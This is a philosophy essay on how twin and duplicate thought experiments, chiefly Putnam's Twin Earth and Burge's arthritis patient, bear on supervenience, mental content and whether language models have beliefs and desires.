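# Twin and duplicate cases as arguments about belief and desire in AI systems

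## Mental content, duplicates and the question about machines

A twin case is an imagined pair of thinkers who are exactly alike in one respect, usually the make-up of their bodies, but live in different surroundings, belong to different communities or have different pasts. Philosophers use these pairs to work out what a person's thoughts depend on. If two people could be physically identical and still believe different things, something outside their bodies must help determine what each believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* gives the two best-known examples, both from the 1970s. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet whose rivers are filled with a liquid that only looks and tastes like water, and Tyler Burge imagined a patient who misapplies the word "arthritis".

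Putnam and Burge wrote about people, but Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, suggest that philosophers can treat today's language models as old thought experiments made real. Likeness to a believer matters in the dispute over these models too. If a machine does everything a believer does, is it a believer?

### Belief, desire and content

Suppose a woman on her way to work looks out of the window and picks up an umbrella. We would ordinarily explain this by saying that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. The explanation needs both the belief and the desire. Someone who liked getting wet would leave the umbrella at home however sure she was of the rain, and so would someone who thought umbrellas let the water through. A similar example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) supports the general point that no single piece of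 behaviour goes with a given belief, because what a person does also depends on her other beliefs and her desires.

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be the case. It need not involve reflection, since most people believe that they have heads but hardly ever think about it. Beliefs are true or false, whereas desires are satisfied or unsatisfied and tend to move whoever has them to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains the difference in terms of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world fits it. If a woman believes it will rain and the sky stays clear, her belief was wrong. If she wants to stay dry and a bus splashes her, her desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

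Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards something that a sentence can express. An attitude's content is what it is about and what it represents as true, or as something to be made true. English reports content with a "that" clause. If a woman believes that it will rain and a farmer hopes that it will rain, their attitudes differ but have the same content. Two beliefs are different if their contents differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of believing that grass is green and believing that snow is white.

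Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. On the most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The woman's desire to stay dry would then be her readiness to carry an umbrella, call a taxi or stay at home. Dennis Stampe objected that this theory counts too many things as desires. A tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault may, out of nerves, become disposed to serve that way, even though he does not want to double fault. Rival theories explain desire in terms of pleasure, the appearance of something as good, the way a person's attention keeps returning to something, or reward-driven learning. If desire is based on reward-driven learning, a creature that can neither move nor feel could have desires,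 so the choice of theory matters a good deal when asking whether a machine has them.

### Whether a system has content, and which content it has

A language model is a network of simple computing units whose connections each carry a number, called a weight. Training sets the weights by making the network repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Further training on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers turns it into a chatbot.

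Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the weather in Leeds, and it replies that rain is coming and she should take an umbrella. Two questions about this case are easy to confuse. The first is whether any state of the system has content at all, so that there is something the system believes. The second is which content a state has, if it has any. The content might be that it will rain in Leeds, or only that a word like "rain" tends to come after words like those in the question. A person can be confident about one question and unsure about the other. Most people are sure that a dog barking up a tree believes something, but much less sure whether it believes that a squirrel is up there or just that there is something to chase.

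Whether a state represents anything and what it represents are separate questions, but an answer to one can constrain the answer to the other. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which many theories of representation have converged: a state must carry information about some feature of the world, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state's content is whatever causes it, then the content is "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. This answer about what the state represents casts doubt on whether it represents anything, because a state that cannot be wrong does not look like a representation. The usual repair is to say that the state represents flies because evolution or learning selected it for dealing with flies, so a bee that sets it off causes an error.

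Experiments on language models run into the same difficulty. Researchers often look for a model's beliefs with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some feature off the network's internal activity. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose results Millière and Buckner report, tested probes trained to pick out true statements. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They had detected some feature of the model, but it may have been closer to "simple positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia" than to truth. The model may still have beliefs, but the failure shows that a probe's success on one set of sentences is weak evidence about what the internal state represents.

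Philosophers disagree widely about whether language models have beliefs. Some consider it a category error to attribute beliefs to them, and others accept the attribution only as a useful fiction. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that models have real internal representations, but doubt that these are stable enough across different wordings of a question to count as beliefs. Cappelen and Dever argue that models have beliefs and intentions, because people literally and reliably describe them as answering questions, and answering a question presupposes both.

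### Physical, functional and behavioural duplicates

No two things are duplicates in every respect, so anyone who calls two things duplicates needs to specify the respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the position of every molecule of pigment. Her canvas has the same colours, shapes and weight as the original, but El Greco did not paint it, and it would fetch less at auction.

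A physical duplicate of a person has a body that matches hers molecule for molecule, but it can differ from her in where it is, whom it talks to and how it came to exist.

A functional duplicate of a person has the same organisation as that person, so for every state of the person, the duplicate has a state with the same causal role. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, functionalists about belief identify a belief by its causal role, which consists of what typically produces it (seeing dark clouds), what it typically leads to (taking an umbrella), and how it interacts with other mental states. The duplicate may be made of quite different material, so a silicon robot could in principle be a functional duplicate of a person.

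A behavioural duplicate of a person does what she does, and would do what she would do in any circumstances, whatever goes on inside it. Ned Block's imaginary machine comes close, at least in conversation. It stores every possible exchange in a giant database and answers by looking up a match. It converses as well as anyone, yet nothing in it works as a person's mind does. Millière and Buckner add that language models are not literally machines of this kind, since the models produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount of that data.

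Given the same laws of nature, a physical duplicate is also a functional and behavioural duplicate. But a functional duplicate need not be a physical one, as the silicon robot shows, and a behavioural duplicate need not be a functional one, as Block's machine shows. Much of the dispute about machines is over which of these kinds of duplicate must share a believer's beliefs. Representationalists hold that a believer must have an inner representation that plays the right part in its thinking. Dispositionalists think that belief depends on the pattern of actual and potential behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. A dispositionalist can credit him with beliefs about filing deadlines without knowing what, if anything, is in his head.

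To compare twins fairly, one has to describe their behaviour as sounds and movements, without mentioning content. Saying that both are "asking for water" assumes that they mean the same thing, which may be the point in dispute.

### Supervenience

Philosophers state the general claim behind all this with the term *supervenience*. Content supervenes on a set of properties if no two possible subjects alike in those properties differ in content. Write P(x) for everything about x that falls within the chosen set, such as its complete physical make-up, and C(x) for all the contents of x's beliefs and desires. The claim is then:

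**for all possible x and y, if P(x) = P(y), then C(x) = C(y)**

In the forger's case, the arrangement of colours on a canvas supervenes on its molecules and the price does not.

The word "possible" makes this a modal claim, which is a claim about what could or could not be so. In the form given here, x and y may belong to different possible worlds. A weaker form compares only subjects within one world. Putnam's two planets can lie in a single universe, so his pair would count against both forms. Burge compares a patient with the same patient in circumstances that never came about, so his case counts only against the stronger form. Some things are impossible only because the laws of nature forbid them, and a philosopher who denies supervenience by citing a pair that those laws forbid has not shown that anyone could ever meet such a pair.

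Individualism, or internalism about content, is the view that the formula holds when P covers only what lies within the thinker's own body. Anti-individualism, which most writers call externalism, is the view that the nature of many mental states depends partly on the individual's relations to a wider environment. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, framed the question as whether thinking that water quenches thirst supervenes on properties intrinsic to the thinker, and cited a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers sided with externalism. She also came to doubt the question, arguing that no way of drawing the line between internal and external properties sorts the rival views correctly.

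A single pair is enough to refute the formula, because the formula covers all pairs. What the critic needs is this:

**there are a possible x and a possible y such that P(x) = P(y) and C(x) ≠ C(y)**

If beliefs are nothing more than brain states, then their content must supervene on brain states. A single possible pair with matching brains and different beliefs would therefore refute the proposal, whatever the neuroscientific details. A pair alike in physical make-up is also alike in organisation and behaviour, so the same example counts against supervenience on those too. The argument depends on whether such a pair is possible and whether their beliefs would differ in content, and critics of Putnam and Burge have contested both.

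But a pair of this kind does not show that any given machine has content. The argument assumes that its two thinkers already have beliefs, and it covers only those two. The formula would not show that a machine has content either, even if it were true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a washing machine and a paper bag are mentally alike because neither has any mental properties. So the formula would hold without exception even if nothing had content.

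The question of whether a system has content needs its own, weaker version of the formula:

**for all possible x and y, if P(x) = P(y), then C(x) is empty only if C(y) is empty**

Putnam's twins don't refute this claim, since both of them have thoughts. A physical duplicate with no thoughts would refute both it and the original formula.

The weaker version is also the one needed to argue from a person to a machine. If a person has beliefs, a machine matches her in P, and P settles whether a thing has content, then the machine has content. Showing that the machine believes what she believes would take the original formula. The hard part is defending the claim about P, because supervenience means only that two sets of properties vary together. Simon Blackburn, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, thought supervenience "usually quite uninteresting by itself" and cared about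 why it holds.

### Four uses of duplicates

Philosophers use duplicates in two opposite kinds of argument. In a difference argument, they start from duplicates who differ in mental content and conclude that the properties the duplicates share do not determine content. Twin Earth is the standard example, and Swampman, an exact copy of a man that forms by chance, extends the method to a being with no past. In a sameness argument, they reason that because a system matches a believer in the respects that matter, it has beliefs too.

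Philosophers have also used duplicates to define what psychology studies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn argued that psychologists explain twins' behavior in the same way because it has the same inner causes. Philosophers who want a kind of mental content that fits these explanations call it narrow content, which physical duplicates always share.

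| Use | What the pair shares | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show dependence on surroundings | Physical make-up | Two physical duplicates could live in different surroundings and differ in what they believe. | Physical make-up does not fix which content a thinker's states have. |
| To deny thoughts to a being without a history | Physical make-up | Thought requires a certain kind of history, and a chance duplicate of a thinker has none. | The duplicate has no thoughts. |
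| To extend belief to a machine that resembles a believer | Functional organisation or behaviour | A person has beliefs, and a machine matches her in every respect that matters to having them. | The machine has beliefs. |
| To isolate what duplicates share | Physical make-up | Psychology explains behaviour by inner causes, and physical duplicates share all of these. | Psychology should classify mental states by what duplicates have in common. |

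## Same person, different surroundings: Twin Earth and arthritis

Putnam invented Twin Earth to attack a theory of meaning. Philosophers had long assumed that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. (The extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits.) In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam argued that these assumptions cannot both be right, because two people could be in the same psychological state while their words applied to different things.

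### Putnam's two planets

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Many of its people speak what they call English, and someone on Earth may have an identical copy there. But the liquid in its rivers and oceans is XYZ, Putnam's abbreviation for a long chemical formula, instead of H2O. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell it from water. It falls as rain, tastes like water and quenches thirst. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same thing on both planets. After analysing a sample, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

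Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, before chemists on either planet knew what the liquids were made of. An Earthling called Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth had the same feelings and said the same words to themselves. Neither they nor anyone they could ask was able to describe a difference between the liquids. Even so, Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ, as they do today. He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head."

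Why think that the word already had so definite an extension in 1750? Putnam's answer comes from the way people teach such words. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water". He doesn't mean that anything with the same look and taste counts. He means that anything counts if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and finding out what is the same liquid may take a great deal of science. Putnam's rule, put in terms of possible worlds, is roughly this:

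**for every possible world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world**

A rival rule would end "as the sample in W". Under that rule, XYZ would be water in any world where people pointed to XYZ when they taught the word. Putnam thought speakers intend the rule with the actual sample. So an Englishman of 1750 who called a flask of XYZ "water" would have been wrong, though no one at the time could have proved it.

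Putnam also gave the example of elms and beeches. He could not tell them apart, and his idea of each was the same, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms because other people in his community could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour, and said that philosophers had thought of words as tools like hammers when many are more like steamships, which need a crew. On a Twin Earth where speakers had swapped the words "elm" and "beech", his molecule-for-molecule copy would mean beech by "elm".

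### Burge's patient

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, kept the liquids the same and changed only the way other people talk. A man has had arthritis for years. He believes, correctly, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom of it. He comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor. The doctor replies that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

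Now imagine that the same man lives the same life, from birth up to the moment he speaks to the doctor, in a different community. Doctors, dictionary writers and well-informed lay people there use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments, including some outside the joints. The man's body has the same history, he feels the same pains, and he hears and says the same words at the same times. In both versions he picked up the word from casual conversation or reading and was never corrected on how he used it.

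Burge concludes that the man in the second community does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, that his father had arthritis, or that stiff joints are a symptom of it. None of the man's words means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. When he tells the doctor "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses some other belief, which may well be true. The doctor's reply does not affect this conclusion, since, as Burge remarks, the man could have dropped dead as soon as he had spoken.

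### From words to thoughts

Putnam had written that the two Oscars could be exact duplicates in their thoughts. Burge (1982) denied this in *Other Bodies*. He retold Twin Earth with Adam and his counterpart, who know no chemistry, although scientists on each planet know the formula of their own liquid. Adam hopes there is some water within twenty miles. His counterpart uses the same words but hopes there is some *twater*, Burge's name for the other liquid, within twenty miles. If Burge is right, the two men differ in what they hope as well as in what their words refer to.

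A sceptic might think the difference is shallow, and Burge described a case where it would be. Alfred looks at an apple and believes that it is wholesome. If someone had swapped it for an identical-looking apple that was rotten inside, his belief would have been false instead of true. But he would have thought of both apples in the same way, so Burge counted this as one content applied to two objects.

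The water case is different because of how "water" works in a "that" clause. A report of Adam's hope cannot safely replace "water" with "H2O", because Adam has never heard of H2O. The word "water" captures how Adam thinks of the stuff as well as which stuff it is, so a report that uses it is correct for his hope but not for his counterpart's. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, a review of a volume of Burge's essays, concludes that Putnam's slogan is misleading, because meanings are in the head even though what makes them the meanings they are lies partly outside it.

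Burge also showed that a difference in the linguistic community alone can change what a person believes. Putnam's elm example had already suggested that it can change what a word refers to. The arthritis case also widens the range of beliefs affected, since people half-understand many words besides the names of liquids, metals and trees. Burge concluded that virtually no belief or desire can be explained by looking at the individual alone. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that the example does not support such a general conclusion. Even if he is right, a single pair of duplicates with different beliefs is enough to refute individualism.

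### The three-step argument

Burge later described a pattern common to several of his cases, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets it out in three steps:

1. A person can think about a certain kind of thing, as such, without knowing everything about its nature.
2. The same person, unchanged in body and inner experience, could have lived in surroundings where her words applied to something slightly different, so that the mistaken things she says would be true.
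3. In those surroundings she could not have thought about the original kind as such.

It follows that what a person can think depends partly on her relations to her surroundings.

The arthritis case fits the pattern because what the patient says about his thigh is false at home and true in the other community. A mistake is harder to find in the water case, but Burge supplies one. Someone mischievously tells Adam that water lacks oxygen, and he believes it. His counterpart hears the same words and comes to believe something true, provided XYZ contains no oxygen. Burge's third example is a man who fully understands the word "sofa" but, on misleading evidence, comes to think that sofas are works of art or religious objects. In the imagined community, the things people call "sofas" really are such objects. Burge also gave a related argument about perception.

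All three examples assume that people don't know everything about the things they think about. What a disease or a liquid is doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so a person can be wrong about arthritis and still be thinking about arthritis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who resists the argument must somehow deny this assumption, and denying it looks unreasonable. That conclusion seems hasty, because a critic can agree that people are ignorant about most of the things they think about and still hold that misunderstanding a word is different from being wrong about a disease.

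### Does the patient believe what he says?

Burge's patient could have corrected his mistake by checking any dictionary, so it looks like a mistake about language. On this reading, he believes that he has some rheumatoid ailment in his thigh and falsely believes that "arthritis" is the word for it. His belief about the thigh would then be the same in both communities.

Pitt defends a view of this sort in *Loar's Compromised Internalism* and points out that the second community matters less to Burge's argument than it seems to. If the patient at home believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, despite misunderstanding the word, then other people's usage already helps determine what he believes. If he doesn't believe it, the comparison with another community shows nothing.

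Burge argues that we should take the patient at his word because we naturally do so, and because a literal reading is right unless there is a reason to reject it. Burge says that he himself once believed a fortnight was ten days. People understand this without trouble, even though the belief could not have been true.

Pitt's first answer is that we try to be charitable when we say what people believe. Arthritis outside the joints is impossible by definition, so on the literal reading an intelligent man has an incoherent belief. His second answer uses the example of Marge, who says that you can judge a diamond by the number of its faucets. It would be natural to report that she believes this, but no one supposes that she was thinking about plumbing. She was thinking of facets and used the wrong word, so a report can be natural without being literally true.

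Marge's case shows that naturalness is weak evidence, but Burge's patient may not be much like her. Once corrected, Marge would presumably change the word and keep her beliefs about diamonds, whereas the patient drops his view and wonders what else could be wrong with him. If he had believed only that he had some rheumatoid ailment in his thigh, the doctor's remark about joints would have given him no reason to change his mind.

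We can't always take a speaker's words literally, though. Burge once said he was not convinced that we should reinterpret someone who thinks "orangutan" is the word for a fruit drink. Pitt reports that Burge has since disowned the idea that such a person believes an orangutan is a fruit drink. But then some misunderstandings do leave a person without the concept, and Burge's argument requires that the arthritis patient's not be one of them. *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited* (Dierig 2025) sets the arthritis case aside because so many philosophers doubt the intuition behind it. It rests externalism on Twin Earth, where Oscar is ignorant of chemistry but uses the word "water" as competently as anyone else without a scientific education.

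### One word, two concepts

Frances (2016), in *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism*, presents another objection to the claim that a half-informed speaker has beliefs about arthritis. A teenager called Alf learns that his Uncle Bob had arthritis and often says so, without ever considering whether arthritis has anything to do with joints. Later, at medical school, Alf learns the definition but comes to think that "arthritis" is ambiguous, as "bank" is. He now says "Uncle Bob had arthritis", thinking of the condition he heard about as a boy, and "Uncle Bob didn't have arthritis", thinking of the one in his lectures.

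Alf is confused but not irrational, so it seems that he must be using two concepts. The one he learned in medical school is surely the concept of arthritis, since he knows the definition and much else about the disease. His childhood concept must be a different one. Medical school has not changed that concept, because he still uses it to recall what he thought as a boy. So the teenage Alf had no beliefs about arthritis, since by stipulation he had not acquired the concept in any other way.

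The objection does not depend on Alf ever going to medical school. If he merely could have become confused like this, then his teenage concept was not the concept of arthritis, and the same would hold for almost anyone who doesn't know the definition. Frances guesses that hundreds of millions of English speakers are like that. Burge's patient would then never have had the belief that was supposed to distinguish him from his counterpart.

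Frances replies by running the same argument with gold. In this example, a woman who knows no chemistry thinks that pure gold is yellow. A physicist tells her that the element with atomic number 79 is called "gold" and, let us pretend, is almost white. She could reasonably conclude that there are two substances called "gold". By the reasoning used on Alf, she never had any beliefs about gold, and neither did practically anyone before modern chemistry. Frances takes this to be plainly false and concludes that at least one of the premises is false.

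He traces the mistake to the word "concept". If a concept is everything a person associates with a word, then Alf does have two concepts. But his boyhood associations have probably changed since, and a person doesn't need any particular set of associations to have beliefs about arthritis. If a concept is instead what a word contributes to whether a sentence is true, then Alf may be using the same concept twice without noticing.

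A critic could accept the result about gold, but would then have to explain how people said for centuries that gold was yellow without being able to believe it. A critic who drops the objection about gold but keeps the one about arthritis has conceded the main point, because beliefs about gold would be enough to refute individualism.

### Are the twins really duplicates?

The human body is largely water, so if Oscar's body contains H2O and his counterpart's contains XYZ, the two are not physical duplicates. A difference in their beliefs would then not show that belief depends on more than physical make-up. An argument against individualism needs exact copies, although Putnam's argument did not.

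In *Other Bodies* Burge admitted that exact identity between the twins is implausible if the example is water, and recommended using something people don't swallow, such as aluminium. Suppose Twin Earth has a different metal that looks like aluminium and has many of the same uses. A man who knows only that sailors use "aluminium" masts can then have a counterpart there who matches him molecule for molecule. Dierig makes the same change to the example.

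The arthritis case works as stated because it puts the same body in two communities. It also needs no unusual chemistry. The laws of nature may not allow a liquid that behaves just like water in daily life but is a completely different compound, whereas dictionary writers could easily have defined "arthritis" more broadly.

### Could the twin think about water?

The remaining step is the claim that Adam's counterpart cannot think about water. A critic could resist this by saying that XYZ is a sort of water. If "water" just means a colourless, drinkable liquid that boils at 100 °C, then both planets have water and both men have beliefs about it. Burge finds it obvious, without argument, that XYZ is not water. He adds that the critic would have to say the same about aluminium and helium, which he thinks is completely implausible.

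Putnam himself offered an alternative by calling "water" an indexical, a word like "I" or "here" that refers to different things depending on who uses it and where. When Putnam thinks "I have a headache", his copy on Twin Earth thinks the same thing, although each "I" refers to a different man. If "water" means "the same liquid as the stuff around here", then the twins could share the same thought even though it applies to different liquids, as with Alfred and his apples.

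Burge replied to Putnam's view that "water" is an indexical, like "here", with a case about a traveller. He imagines that Adam flies to Twin Earth, still speaking English, points at a stream of XYZ and says "Water flows in that stream". If "water" meant "the same liquid as the stuff around here", Adam would be right, because "here" would now refer to Twin Earth. But Putnam himself says that Twin Earth has no water, so Adam must be wrong. Unlike "here", then, "water" keeps its reference when the speaker travels. People may well have used indexicals like "this" to introduce the word "water", but that does not make "water" itself an indexical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam later gave up the indexical view.

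Burge also had two positive reasons for thinking that Adam's counterpart has no thoughts about water. The counterpart has never come across water or met anyone who has, and no word in his language means water, so it would be a mystery how he got the concept. And if he did have beliefs about water, many of his most ordinary ones would be false, such as his belief that the stuff in his glass is water, even though he formed them just as Adam did and they serve him equally well.

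Dierig thinks both reasons are inadequate. The claim about how people get concepts needs a theory to support it, and Burge gives none. As for truth, a false belief could still be useful to the counterpart. If he wrongly believes there is water nearby when it is really XYZ, he can still drink it.

Dierig's own argument uses a principle of Saul Kripke's. If a normal speaker sincerely and thoughtfully agrees to a sentence, he believes what it says, and we can report his belief by translating the sentence. On Twin Earth, the sentence "There is water within one kilometre" is true because the local word "water" refers to XYZ. The English sentence with the same spelling is false of Twin Earth because XYZ is not water. A correct translation never turns a truth into a falsehood, so the right translation is "There is twater within one kilometre".

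Dierig sees no reason to say that the counterpart holds both beliefs, one of which he cannot express. If people had the same beliefs whenever they had the same images and ways of recognising things, as a critic might propose, then anyone who cannot tell elms from beeches and is told that a tree is an elm would also believe that it is a beech. Dierig thinks we should not credit a person with an extra belief without a reason. This shows that the counterpart does not have the extra belief. Burge makes the stronger claim that he could not have it, but the weaker one is enough to refute individualism.

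### Dry Earth

On Twin Earth, the counterpart's word always refers to some liquid. Philosophers have also imagined a planet with no such liquid, which they call Dry Earth. Ball (2007) discusses several versions in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*. In Colin McGinn's, hydrogen and oxygen exist but are so rare and scattered that they never combine. Chemists who understand both elements work out that H2O is possible, and so acquire a concept of something they have never encountered. In a version that goes back to Burge, everyone has the illusion of seeing a liquid in lakes and drinking it from taps, and chemists theorize that it is H2O. Burge thought these people could still have the concept of water, because their talk and their chemistry would be enough to distinguish water from twater.

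These cases count against the general claim, sometimes drawn from Twin Earth, that nobody can have the concept of water without having had contact with water. Ball points out that a thought experiment like Twin Earth shows only that a particular person in particular circumstances lacks a concept. Some philosophers require only contact with a substance's ingredients. But Adam's counterpart may have had plenty of contact with hydrogen and oxygen, so this weaker requirement can't explain why he has no concept of water.

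Suppose Dry Earth has no chemists, and no one there has any opinion about what the liquid they seem to see is made of. What does a woman there mean by "water"? Burge discussed a more extreme case, in which Adam has his usual physical history but there is no water and there are no other speakers. Burge found it incredible that Adam would have beliefs about water, since nothing about Adam would make his word "water" mean water instead of twater or any number of other things.

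In Putnam's story, XYZ gave the counterpart's word a different meaning. On a Dry Earth without chemists, nothing gives the woman's word a meaning in this way. Her word might express a purely descriptive concept, such as that of a clear, drinkable liquid, which would be true of both H2O and XYZ. Or it might express no concept at all, in which case she only seems to herself to believe something about the lake. The question is now whether she has a concept, not which one she has, and answering it would take a theory of what gives a word or a mental state any content.

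Even on the bleaker answer, she would still have a mind, with beliefs about chairs and headaches. Burge assumed that his deluded community was not deluded about everything. So this version of Dry Earth does not refute the weaker supervenience claim, because refuting it would require a duplicate with no thoughts at all.

### What both twins already have

Burge's and Dierig's arguments assume that the people in them have beliefs, so they would not persuade someone who suspected that Adam's counterpart was only making noises. Burge's patient already has many true beliefs about arthritis before anyone asks about his thigh, and the patient's counterpart has learned a slightly different concept in the ordinary way, from the people around him. One of Burge's reasons for concluding that Adam's counterpart has no thoughts about water is that the counterpart's beliefs are as successful as Adam's. Dierig's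 argument starts from a normal speaker who sincerely agrees to a sentence after thinking about it.

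## What Burge thinks an imagined case can show

Burge does not think that relying on imagined cases weakens his arguments. Nobody expects to find a planet with XYZ in its rivers, and no doctor will ever watch the same man live two lives in two communities. In *Other Bodies*, Burge concedes that Adam and his counterpart could hardly match physically if the example is water, but calls this "irrelevant to the force of the example".

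This remark and the way Burge builds his cases suggest a general view of what imagined cases are for, though the view is reconstructed from things he wrote over several decades. An imagined pair tests a concept we already have, such as the concept of believing that one has arthritis. It can show what the concept allows, requires or excludes. The argument doesn't depend on how likely such a pair is, so the fact that nobody will ever meet one is not an objection.

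### A possible pair can be an unlikely one

Individualism is a claim about every possible pair of duplicates, so Burge needs only one pair as a counterexample, however strange their circumstances. Unusual cases would be a problem if he were trying to find out what most believers are like. In the same way, a critic can fairly complain when a drug company tests a painkiller only on young athletes, because the company wants to know what the drug will do for most patients, who are older and less fit.

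The Philosophers' Magazine makes the same point about a much older example from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara. Someone reasonably and correctly believes that there is a fire over there, but a trick in the situation keeps him from knowing it. Staging this with real people would waste money, since the lesson is already clear. Likewise, a lecturer can know that he could hold a banana throughout a lecture, although he has never done it.

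An imagined case fails if it is impossible. Burge's story would contradict itself, for example, if the patient picked up the word "arthritis" from conversation in a community without language. So a critic of Burge has to show that something in the story could not happen, not just that it never will.

### What the story leaves us to judge

Burge says from the start what the arthritis patient believes in his own community. For the second community, Burge first describes the man's life without mentioning any beliefs, then adds that the man there has no beliefs about arthritis. He calls this last step "an interpretation of the counterfactual case, or an addition to it".

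Examining the man's body could not confirm or refute that step, because his body is the same in both lives. We have to rely on our grasp of when it is right to say that someone believes something about arthritis. Nimtz (2010) defends a general account of this kind, arguing that philosophical thought experiments depend on conditionals about what would be true if things were different. To judge whether a pipe would have burst had it frozen, we need evidence about pipes and ice. In Nimtz's view, we judge the philosopher's conditional by the conditions that tacitly guide how we apply our own words, and our entitlement to accept it does not rest on empirical evidence.

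On Burge's approach, we have to describe an imagined situation in our own words, with their actual meanings, even when the people in it speak differently. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mohan Matthen contrasts this with the approach of David Chalmers, who considers what a word would have meant if the imagined situation had been the actual one. For Burge, it is irrelevant that the patient's neighbours in the second community would say "he believes he has arthritis", because they would be using another concept.

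If Burge is right about the patient, our concept allows a person to have beliefs about arthritis while misunderstanding what it is, and it excludes such beliefs for the man in the second community. It is harder to show what a concept *requires*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways someone might come to think about water: by contact with it, by talking to people who have the concept, or by theorising about it. A single example can refute the claim that one of these is indispensable, as the example of the chemists of Dry Earth does for contact. But no example can prove that a thinker must use at least one of them, since there might be another way that nobody has thought of.

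Burge seems to have wanted his cases to lead to this sort of inquiry. He wrote in 1986 that their interest lay more in "opening routes for exploring the concepts of objectivity and the mental" than in defeating individualism.

### A pair that Burge calls impossible

Burge rejects some pairs that people think they can imagine. In *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, Burge and Muñoz-Suárez (2014) discuss an old puzzle in which two people with the same functional organisation look at the same object, and one sees it as red while the other sees it as green. Burge thinks this is impossible if the two people and their ancestors have had the same relations to their surroundings, because what a person sees a thing as depends on the pattern of those relations. If both people normally go into corresponding states when they meet red things, both see those things as red.

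He does allow a similar case. If the two people's brains differ in the right way, a fire engine could look red to both of them although the experience feels different to each. Someone who thinks he can imagine the first pair may be imagining this one instead. So Burge doesn't treat the feeling that one can imagine a case as proof that it is possible, and he is willing to let a theory of perception overrule that feeling.

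### Shadows, cracks and edges

Burge's examples of arthritis, water and sofas all involve words, which leaves open whether the argument works for creatures that don't talk. In 1986 he extended it to perception. He imagined a person in whom small shadows usually cause a certain type of visual state, and cracks occasionally cause it too. When a crack causes the state, the person mistakes it for a shadow. In a second case, the same person lives in surroundings that contain no such shadows, and cracks cause every state of this type. It would be odd to say that he mistakes every crack for a kind of shadow he has never encountered. Burge concludes that this person sees the cracks as cracks.

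Burge argued that this is more than another intuition, because the science of vision already sorts visual states by what they represent in the world. His example was David Marr's 1982 theory of how the brain might get from a pattern of light on the retina to information about objects.

One early stage of the process looks for sudden changes in brightness. Write I(x) for the brightness of the image at position x along a line that runs from a dark wall to a pale floor. Brightness climbs steeply where the wall ends. Its rate of change, I′(x), is greatest in the middle of the climb. The rate at which that rate changes, I″(x), is positive just before the middle and negative just after it, so it must pass through zero:

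**a zero-crossing is a point x where I″(x) = 0 and I″ changes sign**

(Marr's own calculation blurs the image first and works in two dimensions.)

A zero-crossing is a feature of the image. An edge is a place in the world where the lighting changes abruptly, or where a surface changes in how much light it reflects, how far away it is or which way it faces. Matthen's review explains Burge's point that zero-crossings set off certain states in the visual system, but we can make sense of what the system does with those states only if they represent edges. If stray light produced a zero-crossing where there was no edge, the system would have registered the image correctly but misrepresented the world. If the surroundings had been different, the same response to a zero-crossing would not have represented an edge.

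Matthen thinks this argument "goes well beyond intuition", because it depends on what scientists need in order to explain vision. He adds that Burge still has to extend it explicitly to beliefs and other states that involve language. That is a large gap if the aim is to learn about belief.

### The dispute over Marr

Francescotti names Patricia Kitcher and Robert Van Gulick as others who, like Burge, took Marr's theory to be a successful externalist theory. Frances Egan describes this reading in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* and rejects it. In her view, the theory identifies a visual mechanism by the mathematical function it computes, and a mechanism in quite different surroundings could compute the same function. She thinks describing the mechanism's states in terms of edges helps to explain how the computation is useful to an animal in its actual environment, but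 that representing edges is not part of what makes them the states they are.

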